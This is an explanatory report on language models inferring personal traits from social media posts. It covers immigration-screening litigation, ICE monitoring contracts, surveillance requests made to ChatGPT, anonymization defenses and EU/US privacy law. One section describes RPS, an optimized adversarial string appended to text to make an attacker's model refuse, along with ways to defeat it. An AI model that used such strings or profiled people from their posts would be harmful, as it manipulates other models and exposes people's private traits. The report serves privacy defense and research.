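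Its lawyers say that no surveillance technology or screening program identified the three permanent residents who, according to the complaint, faced immigration actions. They also say that the version of the complaint they were answering included no facts about anyone who had lost an immigration benefit because of USCIS's vetting.

On 1 October 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled that the case could go forward, according to EFF (2026), which represents the unions. The government had argued that the unions had no right to sue and that the court had no jurisdiction. A court deciding that kind of motion assumes that plausible allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't mean that he found them to be true. In a related case, *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), which challenges the powers to revoke visas and deport people for what they say, the court had also refused to dismiss the claims for lack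 of standing.

### What the agencies bought

The evidence for the contracts is stronger than the evidence for the program, because the unions found most of the contracts in federal spending records. Descriptions of the tools come largely from vendors' marketing material, so they don't show what officers use.

| Tool | Buyer | What it is supposed to do | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialNet | State Department ($48,500), ICE ($90,354) | Search social networks, chat rooms and forums | Collecting |
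| Dataminr | State Department ($2.8 million) | Search for and collect public information on people, places and things | Collecting |
| Zignal Labs | ICE (five-year contract) | Analyze 8 billion posts a day and select some for clients | Collecting, classifying |
| Tangles | ICE (part of a $2.3 million contract) | Judge the sentiment of a target's posts, identify faces, keep watch lists | Collecting, classifying |
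| ONYX | ICE ($4.2 million) | Track changes in a person's emotions and rate the risk they pose | All three |

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is the agency that arrests and deports people. ONYX comes closest to attribute inference, because its risk rating is a conclusion about a person. But the unions refer only to "AI", which could mean an older classifier or a keyword search. The contracts are therefore weak evidence that the government uses language models to infer attributes.

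ICE has kept adding social media monitoring tools. Kimery (2026), in *ICE contract reveals AI social media monitoring capabilities, raises surveillance questions*, describes a contract with Hootsuite that covers AI-powered monitoring, image recognition and analysis of old posts. ICE also plans to have contractors search social media around the clock for people to deport. NextShark's *ICE plans round-the-clock social media surveillance of immigrants, activists*, citing Wired, reports planned teams of 12 people in Vermont and 16 in California. ICE asked vendors how they would use AI for this work.

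### Watching the agency's critics

ICE also monitors what people post about it, including US citizens, who have no visa to lose. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes an investigation by the Christian Science Monitor and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. The investigation found plans to watch "all social media activities" in real time, and requests for contractors to supply daily reports of "negative references to ICE". ICE says the purpose is to identify threats and dangerous activities that could disrupt its lawful work. It then hired a company called Amivero on an order worth up to $8.19 million, according to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026).

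MATR's *UC Berkeley uncovers ICE’s plans to surveil social media in real time* (2026) reports that a 36-page Homeland Security document from May 2025 authorizes contractors to generate psychological profiles of users. The document also covers finding users' exact locations and recovering messages they deleted. This is stronger evidence of inference than finding negative references, which only requires classifying posts. However, the authorization doesn't show that a contractor has produced such a profile or used a language model to do it.

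Even less is known about intelligence agencies. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026), which focuses on Britain, concludes that the agencies appear to use AI to make sense of public and private data and can probably analyze sentiment and map relationships. The group had to piece this together from leaked documents, vague procurement notices and public statements.

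### The accounts OpenAI banned

OpenAI can see what people ask ChatGPT to do, so its threat reports show more directly how language models are used in surveillance. In February 2025, it described accounts that used its models to write something like sales pitches for a social media listening tool. The operators claimed to have used the tool to report on protests in the West in real time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT “Seem to Originate from China”*.

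OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) covers several similar cases. One user asked for help with project plans and promotional materials for a "probe" that would scan six platforms, including X, Facebook and Reddit, collecting and classifying posts to find extremist speech and ethnic, religious and political content. The user didn't ask ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that any government had used the tool. Another user wanted a proposal for a system to warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. That system would have compared transport bookings with police records and would not have used posts.

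Another user asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticized the Chinese government, and another asked who had organized a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT found only public information, which didn't include the answers. These failures date from 2025 and are not very reassuring, because agents can now identify many account owners.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that accounts probably based in China had asked its models for information about US persons, online forums and the locations of federal buildings, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). These requests, too, were closer to collecting information than to inferring it.

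OpenAI calls the cases in its October 2025 report a limited snapshot and says they appeared to involve individual users rather than institutions adopting its models. Such a report would not include an agency that runs a freely available model on its own computers.

### When nobody checks the inference

Officers can collect posts by someone who has the same name as the person they are screening, and a model can mistake a quotation or a joke for the author's own opinion. The unions argue that AI tools are bad at nuance and context, but they give no error rates.

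Even a low error rate would be hard to manage with so many applicants. The government has approved a plan to require applicants for immigration benefits to list every social media account they have used in the past five years, and estimates that this will affect about 3.5 million people a year. If software wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would produce about 35,000 false flags a year, nearly three times the number of checks USCIS completed in 2025. Officers would have to rush their reviews or accept the flags without checking them.

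Better software wouldn't solve the problem if the category is unclear. According to the unions, John Armstrong, a senior State Department official, testified that support for terrorism could include calling Israel an "apartheid state" or calling for an arms embargo against it. He couldn't remember any concrete guidance on what counts as antisemitism. Even if a model classified every such post correctly, an officer could still use the results to draw a false conclusion about the author. Without a clear definition, nobody can measure the model's error rate either, because there are no agreed correct answers to compare its output with.

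Human review protects people only if officials act on the doubts it raises. The complaint says a State Department official worried that Rümeysa Öztürk, a student, might be punished despite a lack of evidence that she was antisemitic or supported a terrorist organization. The department revoked her visa anyway, and immigration agents detained her. Armstrong reported a similar concern about Mohsen Mahdawi, a Columbia student, because the case against him was tied to protected speech. Agents arrested him at his citizenship interview. Immigration judges later ended both deportation cases because the government hadn't proved that it could remove the students. The unions don't show that AI picked out either student, but the cases show that people can be arrested over a disputed judgment about their views even when officials have raised doubts.

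### What people stop posting

The unions surveyed their members about how they had reacted to the screening.

| Union | Members aware of the screening | Of these, changed their social media activity | Noncitizens who responded | Of these, changed their social media activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto workers (UAW) | 770 | 471 (61%) | 257 | 217 (84%) |
| Teachers (AFT) | 1,008 | 332 (33%) | 54 | 43 (80%) |
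| Communications workers (CWA) | 126 | 41 (33%) | 9 | 4 (44%) |

The changes most often involved criticism of the Trump administration. EFF reports that some members also avoided rallies or union meetings, and that one didn't report a wage theft claim. Many worried about other people. Of the 332 teachers' union members who changed their activity, 122 said they feared for international students they knew.

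These percentages probably overstate the effect on union members in general. The UAW has nearly a million active and retired members, of whom just over 1,000 responded, and worried people had more reason to answer. The unions also had an interest in the result, and they relied on members' own accounts instead of counting posts. The government argues that the surveys don't show a credible threat to any particular member. Still, 264 noncitizens reported changing what they do online, which is good evidence that some people are censoring themselves. They were reacting to the announcements and arrests, so the effect doesn't depend on whether the software works.

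Not posting may not protect people from screening. An ICE document states that people can opt out of its monitoring by not posting, according to *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2026). But in May 2025, the State Department told consular officers vetting visitors to Harvard to consider whether private accounts, or no online presence at all, might be a sign of evasiveness. A student who deleted their accounts to prevent inferences from their posts could therefore seem evasive to a visa officer.

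## Rewriting posts to prevent inference

People who want to keep posting can try to remove the clues from what they write, for example with a commercial text anonymizer, which finds and masks personal details. Staab and colleagues ran the PersonalReddit comments through Microsoft's Azure anonymizer. It put asterisks in place of the names, words for people (such as "husband"), places, organizations, events, dates, ages, numbers and sums of money it detected. GPT-4 then tried to infer the attributes from the remaining text, and its accuracy for location fell only from about 86% to 55%.

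An invented comment shows why the fall was so small:

- **Before:** My husband and I moved to Melbourne in 2011, and I still hate waiting for a hook turn.
- **After:** My * and I moved to * in *, and I still hate waiting for a hook turn.

The software recognizes "Melbourne" as a place but misses "hook turn", which hints at the location to anyone who knows where drivers make them. Some comments contain nothing to mask. In one of the team's examples, the writer finds "this left shark thing" hilarious and mentions walking over to see it live. The left shark was a dancer in the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived nearby.

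The next table shows GPT-4's accuracy for the five attributes that the software was supposed to hide (location, age, occupation, place of birth and income).

| Hardness of the label | Original comments | After the anonymizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (stated outright) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Masking reduced accuracy by 41 percentage points for the easiest labels and by 32 points at hardness 4, where many answers depend on names, which software can mask. At hardness 5, the hardest level, accuracy fell by about 8 points. That figure is very uncertain because it reflects a change in only one answer, from 9 right out of 13 to 8.

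### One model guesses and another rewrites

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, used the attack itself as a defense. Their method, adversarial anonymization, works in rounds:

1. One model reads the text, guesses the attributes that the writer wants to hide and explains what gave them away.
2. A second model uses these explanations to rewrite the revealing parts, removing details or making them more general.
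3. The first model tries again on the new version, without seeing the old one.
4. The process ends when the first model can't infer anything more, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The table applies this to one of their example comments, slightly shortened. The rewrites are invented.

| Version | Text | Writer's age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | I was 9 when the first iPhone was released. Now I am 25. | 28 or 29 |
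| Round 1 | I was 9 when the first iPhone was released. | 28 or 29 |
| Round 2 | I was a kid when the first iPhone came out. | about 24 to 32 |
| Round 3 | The iPhone has come a long way. | unknown |

The first round doesn't hide the writer's age, because a reader can still work it out from the iPhone's release in June 2007. A conventional test would count the round as half a success, since it removed one of the two revealing phrases. Staab and colleagues therefore score an anonymizer by whether a model can still infer the attribute.

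The test used 426 of the shorter PersonalReddit profiles. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original comments and 66.3% after the Azure anonymizer had processed them. Accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds of rewriting by GPT-4 and 41.6% after five. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments without the explanations, five rounds gave less protection than two rounds with them.

Fifty people then rated 200 anonymized versions of synthetic texts. The scores run from 0 to 1.

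| Rating | Azure | GPT-4, round 1 | GPT-4, round 2 | GPT-4, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Keeps the original meaning | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Usable in an online conversation | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The rewritten texts stayed readable, but each round took them further from what the writer had meant.

Broad facts were harder to hide than precise ones. After three rounds of rewriting, GPT-4 still guessed correctly 46% of the time when the label was a country, but only 1.3% of the time when it was a city. The subject of a comment can also be enough for a guess. When someone wrote about which shade of lipstick to wear, the rewriting removed every mention of her sex, but the model still guessed that she was a woman, which she could have prevented only by writing about something else.

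### TRACE-RPS and the text that triggers a refusal

Yan and colleagues extended this method in February 2026. Their defense, TRACE-RPS, has two parts that work very differently.

TRACE gives the rewriting model more precise instructions. A small model reads the comment and a question about the attribute, and the software records which words the model weights most heavily just before it answers. A second model explains its inference step by step, quoting the words that support each step. The rewriting model receives both the list of words and the reasoning.

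RPS leaves the comment's wording unchanged and adds a short string of text that makes the attacker's model refuse to answer. To find this string, a program starts with a fragment written by hand, replaces parts of it at random and keeps any change that makes a refusal more likely. It first looks for a string that makes the reply at least 80% likely to begin with "I". It then tries to raise the chance that the next word is "cannot" or "apologize" to at least 55%. The program needs access to the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words, so Yan and colleagues could tune RPS only on freely available models.

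They tested the defense on synthetic comments, with GPT-4o doing the rewriting. The table shows how many attributes each model still inferred correctly.

| Model reading the comments | Original | Adversarial anonymization | TRACE | TRACE and RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 53.7% | 23.1% | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 57.1% | 18.7% | 18.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 25.7% | 26.7% | not tested |
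| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 26.3% | 23.8% | not tested |

TRACE added little here and did slightly worse than the older method against GPT-4o. It helped more on SynthPAI, where it reduced GPT-4o's accuracy to 33.9%, compared with 41.9% for the older method. On a small set of real Reddit comments, accuracy was 30.0% with TRACE and 41.4% with the older method.

The near-zero scores come from RPS, and there is little evidence that it works on models it wasn't tuned for. In the main test of this, Yan and colleagues tuned one string on three Llama models and tried it on two from the Llama 3.2 family. Accuracy fell to 7% on one and 0% on the other. But all five models come from Meta, and similar training may make them refuse for similar reasons. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 often gave an answer even after starting to refuse. It needed a different kind of string, tuned on Qwen itself, that steers the model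 to a particular wrong answer.

An attacker can also clean the text before inferring anything from it. When GPT-4o removed anything that looked out of place, Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 0% to 33.9%. Cutting a few characters off the end raised Llama 2's accuracy from 1.7% to 27.4%. RPS on its own leaves every clue in the post, so it doesn't protect against a human reader or a model that ignores the string.

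### Age and marriage are harder to hide than a city

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, tested newer models in August. They used GLM-5, a Chinese model from 2026, to infer personal facts from 500 synthetic texts that imply those facts without stating them. They also trained a small model, GRASP, to rewrite text on the user's computer.

| Attribute | Original | Azure | Rewritten by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten by GRASP, most private setting |
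|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 89% | 80% | 22% | 21% |
| Age | 91% | 87% | 72% | 53% |
| Relationship status | 91% | 83% | 68% | 53% |
| Sex | 100% | 84% | 57% | 50% |

Claude's rewriting hid most locations, but GLM-5 still got age and relationship status right about 70% of the time. One reason may be that rewriting usually removes a detail by making it more general. For example, Yan and colleagues advised their rewriting model to change "my husband and I" to "my partner and I". This hides the husband's sex, and perhaps the marriage, but still shows that the writer is in a relationship. Relationship status also has few possible answers, so a model can often guess it correctly with hardly any evidence.

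Training rewarded GRASP for rewriting texts so that a fixed copy of an earlier model could infer less from them. When the training penalized only correct guesses by that copy, GRASP learned to disguise clues just well enough to mislead it. GLM-5, which is more capable than the copy, could still interpret many of the disguised clues and scored 43.0% on the harder texts. When the training penalized any confident guess, right or wrong, GRASP had to remove the clues, and GLM-5's score fell to 37.7%.

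Rewriting still helps against a stronger model. In the SynthPAI test by Yan and colleagues, adversarial anonymization reduced Llama 2's accuracy from 44.9% to 27.8% and Gemini's from 67.5% to 43.9%, a drop of a little over a third for each. But Gemini was almost as accurate on the rewritten comments as Llama 2 had been on the originals. A public post also has to resist inference by models that don't exist yet, and its author can't revise copies that other people have saved.

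### What people manage on their own

Most people don't have the software and have little idea of what a model can infer. *Beyond PII* describes a 2025 survey of 240 people in the United States, each of whom read four short SynthPAI comments. For each comment, they rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of the eight attributes, although only one was inferable. They recognized the inferable attribute 48% of the time. Random ratings would have scored 40%, because two of the five possible ratings counted as a yes. People did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%.

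The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked the participants to rewrite the comment to hide it. The rewrites worked 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT, which had much the same instructions. The participants were rewriting a stranger's invented comment. They might do better with their own posts, since they know their own lives, but nobody would tell them which attribute those posts reveal.

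Failed rewrites often changed the wording but kept the clue. One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the Munich Residenz, a former royal palace. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace", but the reader still inferred Munich, since few famous palaces have that story. A participant succeeded by calling the palace "the local ghost story spot" and referring to the monarch only as a man.

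The researchers classified the strategies used in 124 of the rewrites. About 60% used paraphrasing, which worked in 37% of cases. Making details more general worked in 67%, and deleting them worked in 63%. Vague wording had the highest success rate, 71%, but only about 14 rewrites used it. The researchers had picked similar numbers of successes and failures, so these rates overstate how often each strategy would work in general, but they are useful for comparing strategies.

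People also keep details they consider risky. Krsek, Kabra and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures*, interviewed 21 Reddit users while they tried a disclosure detector on two of their own posts. The detector highlights phrases that reveal something personal and, in one version, labels them with categories such as "health" or "family". The users agreed that 58% of the 851 flagged passages contained a risky disclosure, but they changed only 15% of all flagged passages and 23% of those they considered risky.

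Users rated the passages they left alone as especially important to the meaning of their posts, and detector mistakes weren't the main reason they left them. Someone asking for advice about a marriage has to mention the marriage, and some subreddits require details such as age. Other users had already protected themselves by giving a false age or location, which the detector couldn't distinguish from a real one.

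Seventeen of the 21 participants said they would use the detector or recommend it, partly because it caught things they had overlooked. This is encouraging, although they may have been polite because the tool's researchers were interviewing them. The detector looks for disclosures, so it would probably miss indirect clues, such as a mention of a hook turn.

### What the rewriting costs

Rewriting a post to protect the writer's privacy can remove the details that made it worth posting. In an example from Yan and colleagues, someone remembers a teenage obsession with James Bond and imagines being "a bloke in Montreal" standing in for Sean Connery. TRACE changes the films to "those famous movies and the classics" and the writer to "a person in a city", so readers could not reply with their own favourite Bond film. The model's guess about the writer's sex changes from male to female, but its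 reasoning includes little beyond an emotional connection to films, so the protection seems to depend partly on a stereotype.

GRASP has the same problem at its most private setting. GLM-5 also scored the rewrites on how well they kept the original meaning, giving them 0.36 out of 1 on the harder texts, compared with 0.68 for Claude's. Adding false details instead, such as decoy facts, can keep a post lively, but a false symptom in a support forum could lead people to give dangerous advice.

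The best evidence on health comes from Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*. They rewrote 885 Reddit texts in which people disclosed health conditions. A large model, DeepSeek-V3.2, identified the condition in 49% of the originals and 11% of the rewritten versions. However, these writers had mentioned their conditions, and it is easier to delete "I have Crohn's disease" than every meal and appointment that suggests it. Someone asking for advice about a particular drug may also be unable to hide the diagnosis without deleting the question.

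Using an online service to rewrite a post and hide a diagnosis also discloses the diagnosis to that service. Duan and colleagues avoid this by running everything on the user's own computer, with a model small enough for an ordinary graphics card. When they ran adversarial anonymization on such a model without adapting it, the model hallucinated clues and reduced expressive posts to bland summaries.

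Rewrites kept more of the original meaning when the model checked whether each suspected clue was real before changing anything. On synthetic Reddit comments, the score for preserved meaning rose from 3.5 to 7.1 out of 10. The check reduced privacy only slightly, with DeepSeek's accuracy at inferring personal details rising from 19.5% to 21.3%.

### What platforms can do

None of this helps with posts that other people have already copied, because editing or deleting a comment on Reddit doesn't change the copies. Staab and colleagues took the PersonalReddit comments from PushShift, a huge Reddit archive, a version of which is still publicly available.

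A platform can make it harder to collect new copies of posts by limiting how many requests a program may send. Suppose each request returns ten posts and the limit is 1,000 requests a day. A history of 857 posts, the average in the AutoProfiler study, takes 86 requests, so one program could copy more than 11 histories a day and would need about 21 years to copy 89,000. The limit would hinder a company that wants to profile everyone, unless it collected posts through many accounts at once, but an ex-husband who wants one person's history could still copy it within minutes.

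Reddit began charging for heavy automated access in 2023. The AutoProfiler researchers still collected Reddit users' histories from 2024, which suggests that such charges don't prevent small-scale collection.

Reddit has also let users hide posts and comments from their profile pages since 2025. The evidence that this protects anyone is indirect. AutoProfiler found fewer facts about users with shorter histories, so a stranger who finds only part of a history should learn less. But hidden comments still appear in their original discussions, and anyone with a bulk copy of Reddit's data can sort it by username.

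Deleting a Reddit account removes the username from its posts but leaves the text online. New readers can then no longer tell which posts belong together, so this may protect people better than deleting a few revealing comments, which left most of GraphProfiler's inferences intact. People who want to keep an account can get some of the same benefit by using a separate "throwaway" account for sensitive subjects, but Krsek and colleagues point out that people can reveal enough on a throwaway account to be recognized.

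Finer privacy settings could backfire. Krsek and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with more detailed controls disclosed more than people with weaker ones. Such settings also don't suit someone who posts on Reddit to reach strangers. A warning before publication would suit that user better, because they could change the post before anyone copied it. If the check ran on the user's own device, the platform wouldn't need to see the draft.

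## What the law says about inferred data

The law may restrict what people do with posts they have already copied, which rewriting can no longer protect. How strict the restrictions are depends on where the writer lives, as the following invented case illustrates.

A company copies a public gardening forum and uses a language model to analyze each user's posts. One user, "blightwatch", has never mentioned an illness, but over three years she has complained of shaky hands, constant thirst and blood tests every few months. She also described a week in April when she hardly slept and dug up the whole garden. Tremor, thirst and regular blood tests are common in people who take lithium, so the model infers that she has bipolar disorder. It also infers that she is about 45, divorced and has two children. The company adds her to a list of people with bipolar disorder and sells the list.

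### A guess about a username

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This can include a guess about that person. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are personal data about the candidate.

The company doesn't know her name, but an online identifier is enough to make the data personal if someone could use it to identify her. The GDPR's preamble says to consider the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, including the cost, the time and the technology available, so the answer can change as AI improves. When identifying a gardener would have taken an investigator several days, the company could have argued that nobody would bother. That argument is much weaker now that agents like the one Lermen and colleagues tested can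 name some account owners for a few dollars each.

The company also needs a legal basis for using personal data. Without consent, it would probably claim a "legitimate interest". In a case about Meta, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) ruled that a social network relying on this basis must tell users what the interest is, process only the data strictly necessary for it, and show that users' rights don't outweigh it. A company that copies a forum in secret would fail the first of these conditions, if courts apply the same test to it.

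The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities. A man who pastes his ex-wife's posts into a chatbot may therefore fall outside it, although stalking and harassment laws could still apply to him.

### Sensitive facts revealed indirectly

Under the GDPR, information about a user's age, divorce and children is ordinary personal data. Information about her health is special category data, which Article 9 forbids anyone to process unless a listed exception applies. A company that infers her health from her posts might reply that it collected posts about gardening, not medical records.

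In 2022, the CJEU held in case C-184/20 that data which reveal a sensitive fact indirectly get the same protection as data that state it directly. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's partner, which can reveal the person's sexual orientation. The argument for a narrower reading was that Article 9 of the GDPR refers to data "revealing" political opinions but to data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and that "concerning" suggests a more direct link. The Court rejected this argument, pointing out that the GDPR itself defines health data as data that reveal someone's health status.

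Two years later, the Court applied this to health. One pharmacist had sued another for selling medicines through Amazon without customers' consent to the use of their health data. The medicines didn't require a prescription, so the buyer might have wanted them for someone else. The CJEU (2024) held that the orders were still health data because they could reveal someone's health "by means of an intellectual operation involving collation or deduction", and that this required only a certain degree of probability that the medicines were for the buyer.

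Read literally, this principle covers an enormous amount of data. A cooking forum that stores requests for pasta sauce without garlic or onion holds clues to bowel disease, and the Court says it doesn't matter whether a company is looking for them. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that authorities have interpreted the GDPR so broadly that it has become a "law of everything". The gardening case doesn't depend on how broadly the principle applies, because the company made the inference itself and wrote "bipolar disorder" next to a username.

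### What the user made public

The company's best defence is the exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public". Anyone can read the forum, and she chose to post there.

In the 2023 Meta case, the CJEU read this exception narrowly. Visiting a website about a sensitive subject doesn't make the visit public. Information a user types into a site, or a click on a "Like" button, counts as made public only if the user explicitly chose beforehand, with full knowledge of the facts, to make it available to an unlimited number of people.

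Her complaints about shaky hands may pass that test, but she never published a diagnosis. The Court hasn't decided whether publishing the clues counts as publishing what a model can infer from them. I think it would be hard to say that someone chose "with full knowledge" to reveal a conclusion she didn't know anyone could draw. In *Beyond PII*, participants recognized less than half the time which attribute a model could infer from a short comment.

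Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the CJEU held that even this public statement didn't authorize Meta to process other data about his orientation, from other websites and apps, to show him personalized advertising. If blightwatch had written "I have bipolar disorder" in one post, the company could perhaps have used that statement, but not necessarily everything else that pointed to her illness. The Court also ruled that a platform may not aggregate all the data it has on someone for targeted advertising without any limit on time or type. A file built from a person's entire posting history raises much the same problem.

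### When the guess is wrong

She may not have bipolar disorder. An overactive thyroid can also cause shaky hands, thirst and sleepless weeks, and it requires regular blood tests too. When a condition is rare, most of the people a model flags may not have it.

In the pharmacy case, the Court held that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, so the company can't defend itself by saying its inference was wrong. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. The company could answer that it only recorded a 60% probability, which accurately reports the model's output even if she is healthy. She would then have to challenge the method, or prove that she isn't ill by giving her name and perhaps her medical records to a company she has good reason to distrust.

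She also has rights that don't depend on that argument. She can demand that the company erase data it processed unlawfully, which would include the label even if it were true. She can object to any processing based on legitimate interests, and the company has to stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If she objects to the use of her data for direct marketing, the company has to stop that use without exception.

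She can use these rights only if she knows that the list exists. The GDPR generally gives a company one month to inform people whose data it obtained from another source, unless this would take disproportionate effort. The company could message her through the forum, but if it is selling the list, it probably doesn't plan to comply.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. A leaked draft would have limited special category data to data that reveal a sensitive fact directly, which would have undone the ruling in the Lithuanian case. The Commission dropped this change before publication, as Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*.

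It did propose to change the definition of personal data so that information would no longer count as personal for a company that couldn't identify the person, even if somebody else could. The seller of the list could then have said that, to it, "blightwatch" was just a string of letters. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, reported that the EU's data protection authorities objected that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not".

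The member states agreed with the authorities. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that their position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition.

The disputed parts now concern AI. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes two of the Commission's proposals:

- A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems.
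- A new exception in Article 9 would allow them to process sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets.

The Council kept a version of the first as Article 88bis. noyb (2026), the campaign group that Schrems founded, says the article would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, with only the existing right to object as a safeguard, but White describes it as a clarification of the legal basis that also requires appropriate safeguards. The Council's version also allows sensitive data in AI training, subject to new safeguards. Another campaign group, EDRi (2026), warned that the Commission's exceptions would weaken the protection of inferred sensitive data.

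Even on noyb's reading, Article 88bis would give the company only a legal basis. The company would still need an exception from the ban on processing health data. An exception written for sensitive data that gets into training sets by accident is a poor fit for a company that deliberately asks for a diagnosis. The change could matter much more for her age, divorce and children, which aren't special category data. An easier legal basis might be all the company needs to sell that information.

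None of this is law yet, so the Court's broad reading of sensitive data still applies in December 2026. Negotiations between the institutions can't start until Parliament has agreed its position. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, two committees, one for industry and one for civil liberties, are jointly responsible for the file. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyzed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts alone. Muna Turki still described the GDPR changes as planned in an article of 17 November, listed on netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*.

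### What the AI Act leaves alone

The EU's AI Act doesn't prohibit inferring traits from text. The closest ban, in force since February 2025, covers systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices, to deduce someone's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The words of a post aren't biometric data, and health isn't on the list. The Act also bans inferring people's emotions at work and in schools, but the Commission's guidelines limit this ban to biometric data too. The Act therefore doesn't prohibit an employer from using software to look for signs of sadness in workers' emails.

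Some of the EU AI Act's rules apply to the buyer of the list. The Act bans scoring people over time on their social behaviour or inferred personal characteristics if the score leads to harmful treatment that is in an unrelated context or out of proportion to the behaviour. A landlord who rejected tenants because of a score based on their gardening posts might break this rule. The Act allows AI for pricing life and health insurance but classes it as high-risk, which imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight.

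### The same list in California and Washington

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its best-known health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals, health insurers and their contractors, but not a company that infers diagnoses from forum posts. Much of a user's legal protection therefore depends on the state they live in.

California's Consumer Privacy Act explicitly counts an inference as personal information if a company uses it to build a profile of someone's characteristics, predispositions or behaviour. It also exempts information that a company reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public, which would cover most forum posts. It isn't settled whether inferences from exempt posts are also exempt. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that companies must show people the inferences they have made about them, even those drawn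 from public sources. But that opinion isn't binding, and the exemption became broader in 2023.

If the law does cover the label, the company may sell it until she opts out, which she can't do if she has never heard of the company. Since August 2026, data brokers have also had to process deletion requests that Californians submit through a single state website. A broker that has only her username may not be able to match that username to her request.

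Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 was meant to cover companies that infer health data. Its definition of health data includes information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", and it mentions inferences by algorithms and machine learning. A company needs a person's signed authorization to sell such data, and the authorization expires after a year. The Act also exempts public information, so a company could argue, as in Europe, that everything came from a public forum. A person who had posted about her symptoms could reply, also as in Europe, that she never published the diagnosis.

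| | EU | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover an inferred diagnosis? | Yes, as health data | Yes, if used for a profile | Yes, as health data |
| Are public posts exempt? | Only what the person clearly chose to publish | Mostly | Mostly |
| What must the company have before selling? | Usually explicit consent | Nothing, unless the person opts out | Signed authorization |
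| Can the person sue over the sale? | Yes | No, only regulators can act | Yes |

Washington's law protects her better than California's if she has bipolar disorder, but it does nothing about her age, divorce or children.

### Is combining public facts an intrusion?

These exemptions for public information raise the question of whether a collection of public facts can be more private than the facts themselves. The US Supreme Court considered this in 1989, in a case about journalists who had asked the FBI for a man's criminal record. Most of the entries came from public files in courthouses and police stations around the country. The Court allowed the FBI to refuse, reasoning that a computerized summary exposes a person far more than scattered files that somebody would have to search for. The decision made the phrase "practical obscurity" famous.

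In the EU's best-known case, the Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that a Spanish man, Mario Costeja González, could ask Google to remove links to two newspaper notices from searches for his name. The notices, published in 1998, were about the sale of his property to pay social security debts. The newspaper could keep them online. The court reasoned that a search engine gives anyone a structured overview of a person's life from facts that would otherwise have been very hard to connect. That reasoning applies even more strongly to an agent that writes a 12,800-word dossier, but the remedy works less well because an agent can look for the notices without searching for his name.

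In American constitutional law, a related idea called the mosaic theory holds that many observations, each harmless, can together amount to a search. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. The Supreme Court decided the case on the narrower ground that they had attached a device to his property, but five of the nine justices indicated that such long tracking could itself violate his privacy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police had needed a warrant to obtain 127 days of a suspect's phone location records. These rulings restrict only the government, so they don't affect the company with the list. They may not cover the government's screening of immigrants' posts either, because neither suspect had published his movements.

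Critics of the mosaic theory object that if reading one post is fine and reading 857 is a search, someone has to decide where between them the line falls. They also point out that people have always drawn conclusions from public behaviour. A fellow gardener whose brother takes lithium might have guessed her diagnosis years ago, and few people would call that an intrusion.

The other side can cite the affair that an agent uncovered by comparing the dates of a volunteer's relationships. In the Lithuanian case, the CJEU also said that combining published data makes an intrusion more serious because it builds a particularly detailed picture of someone's private life.

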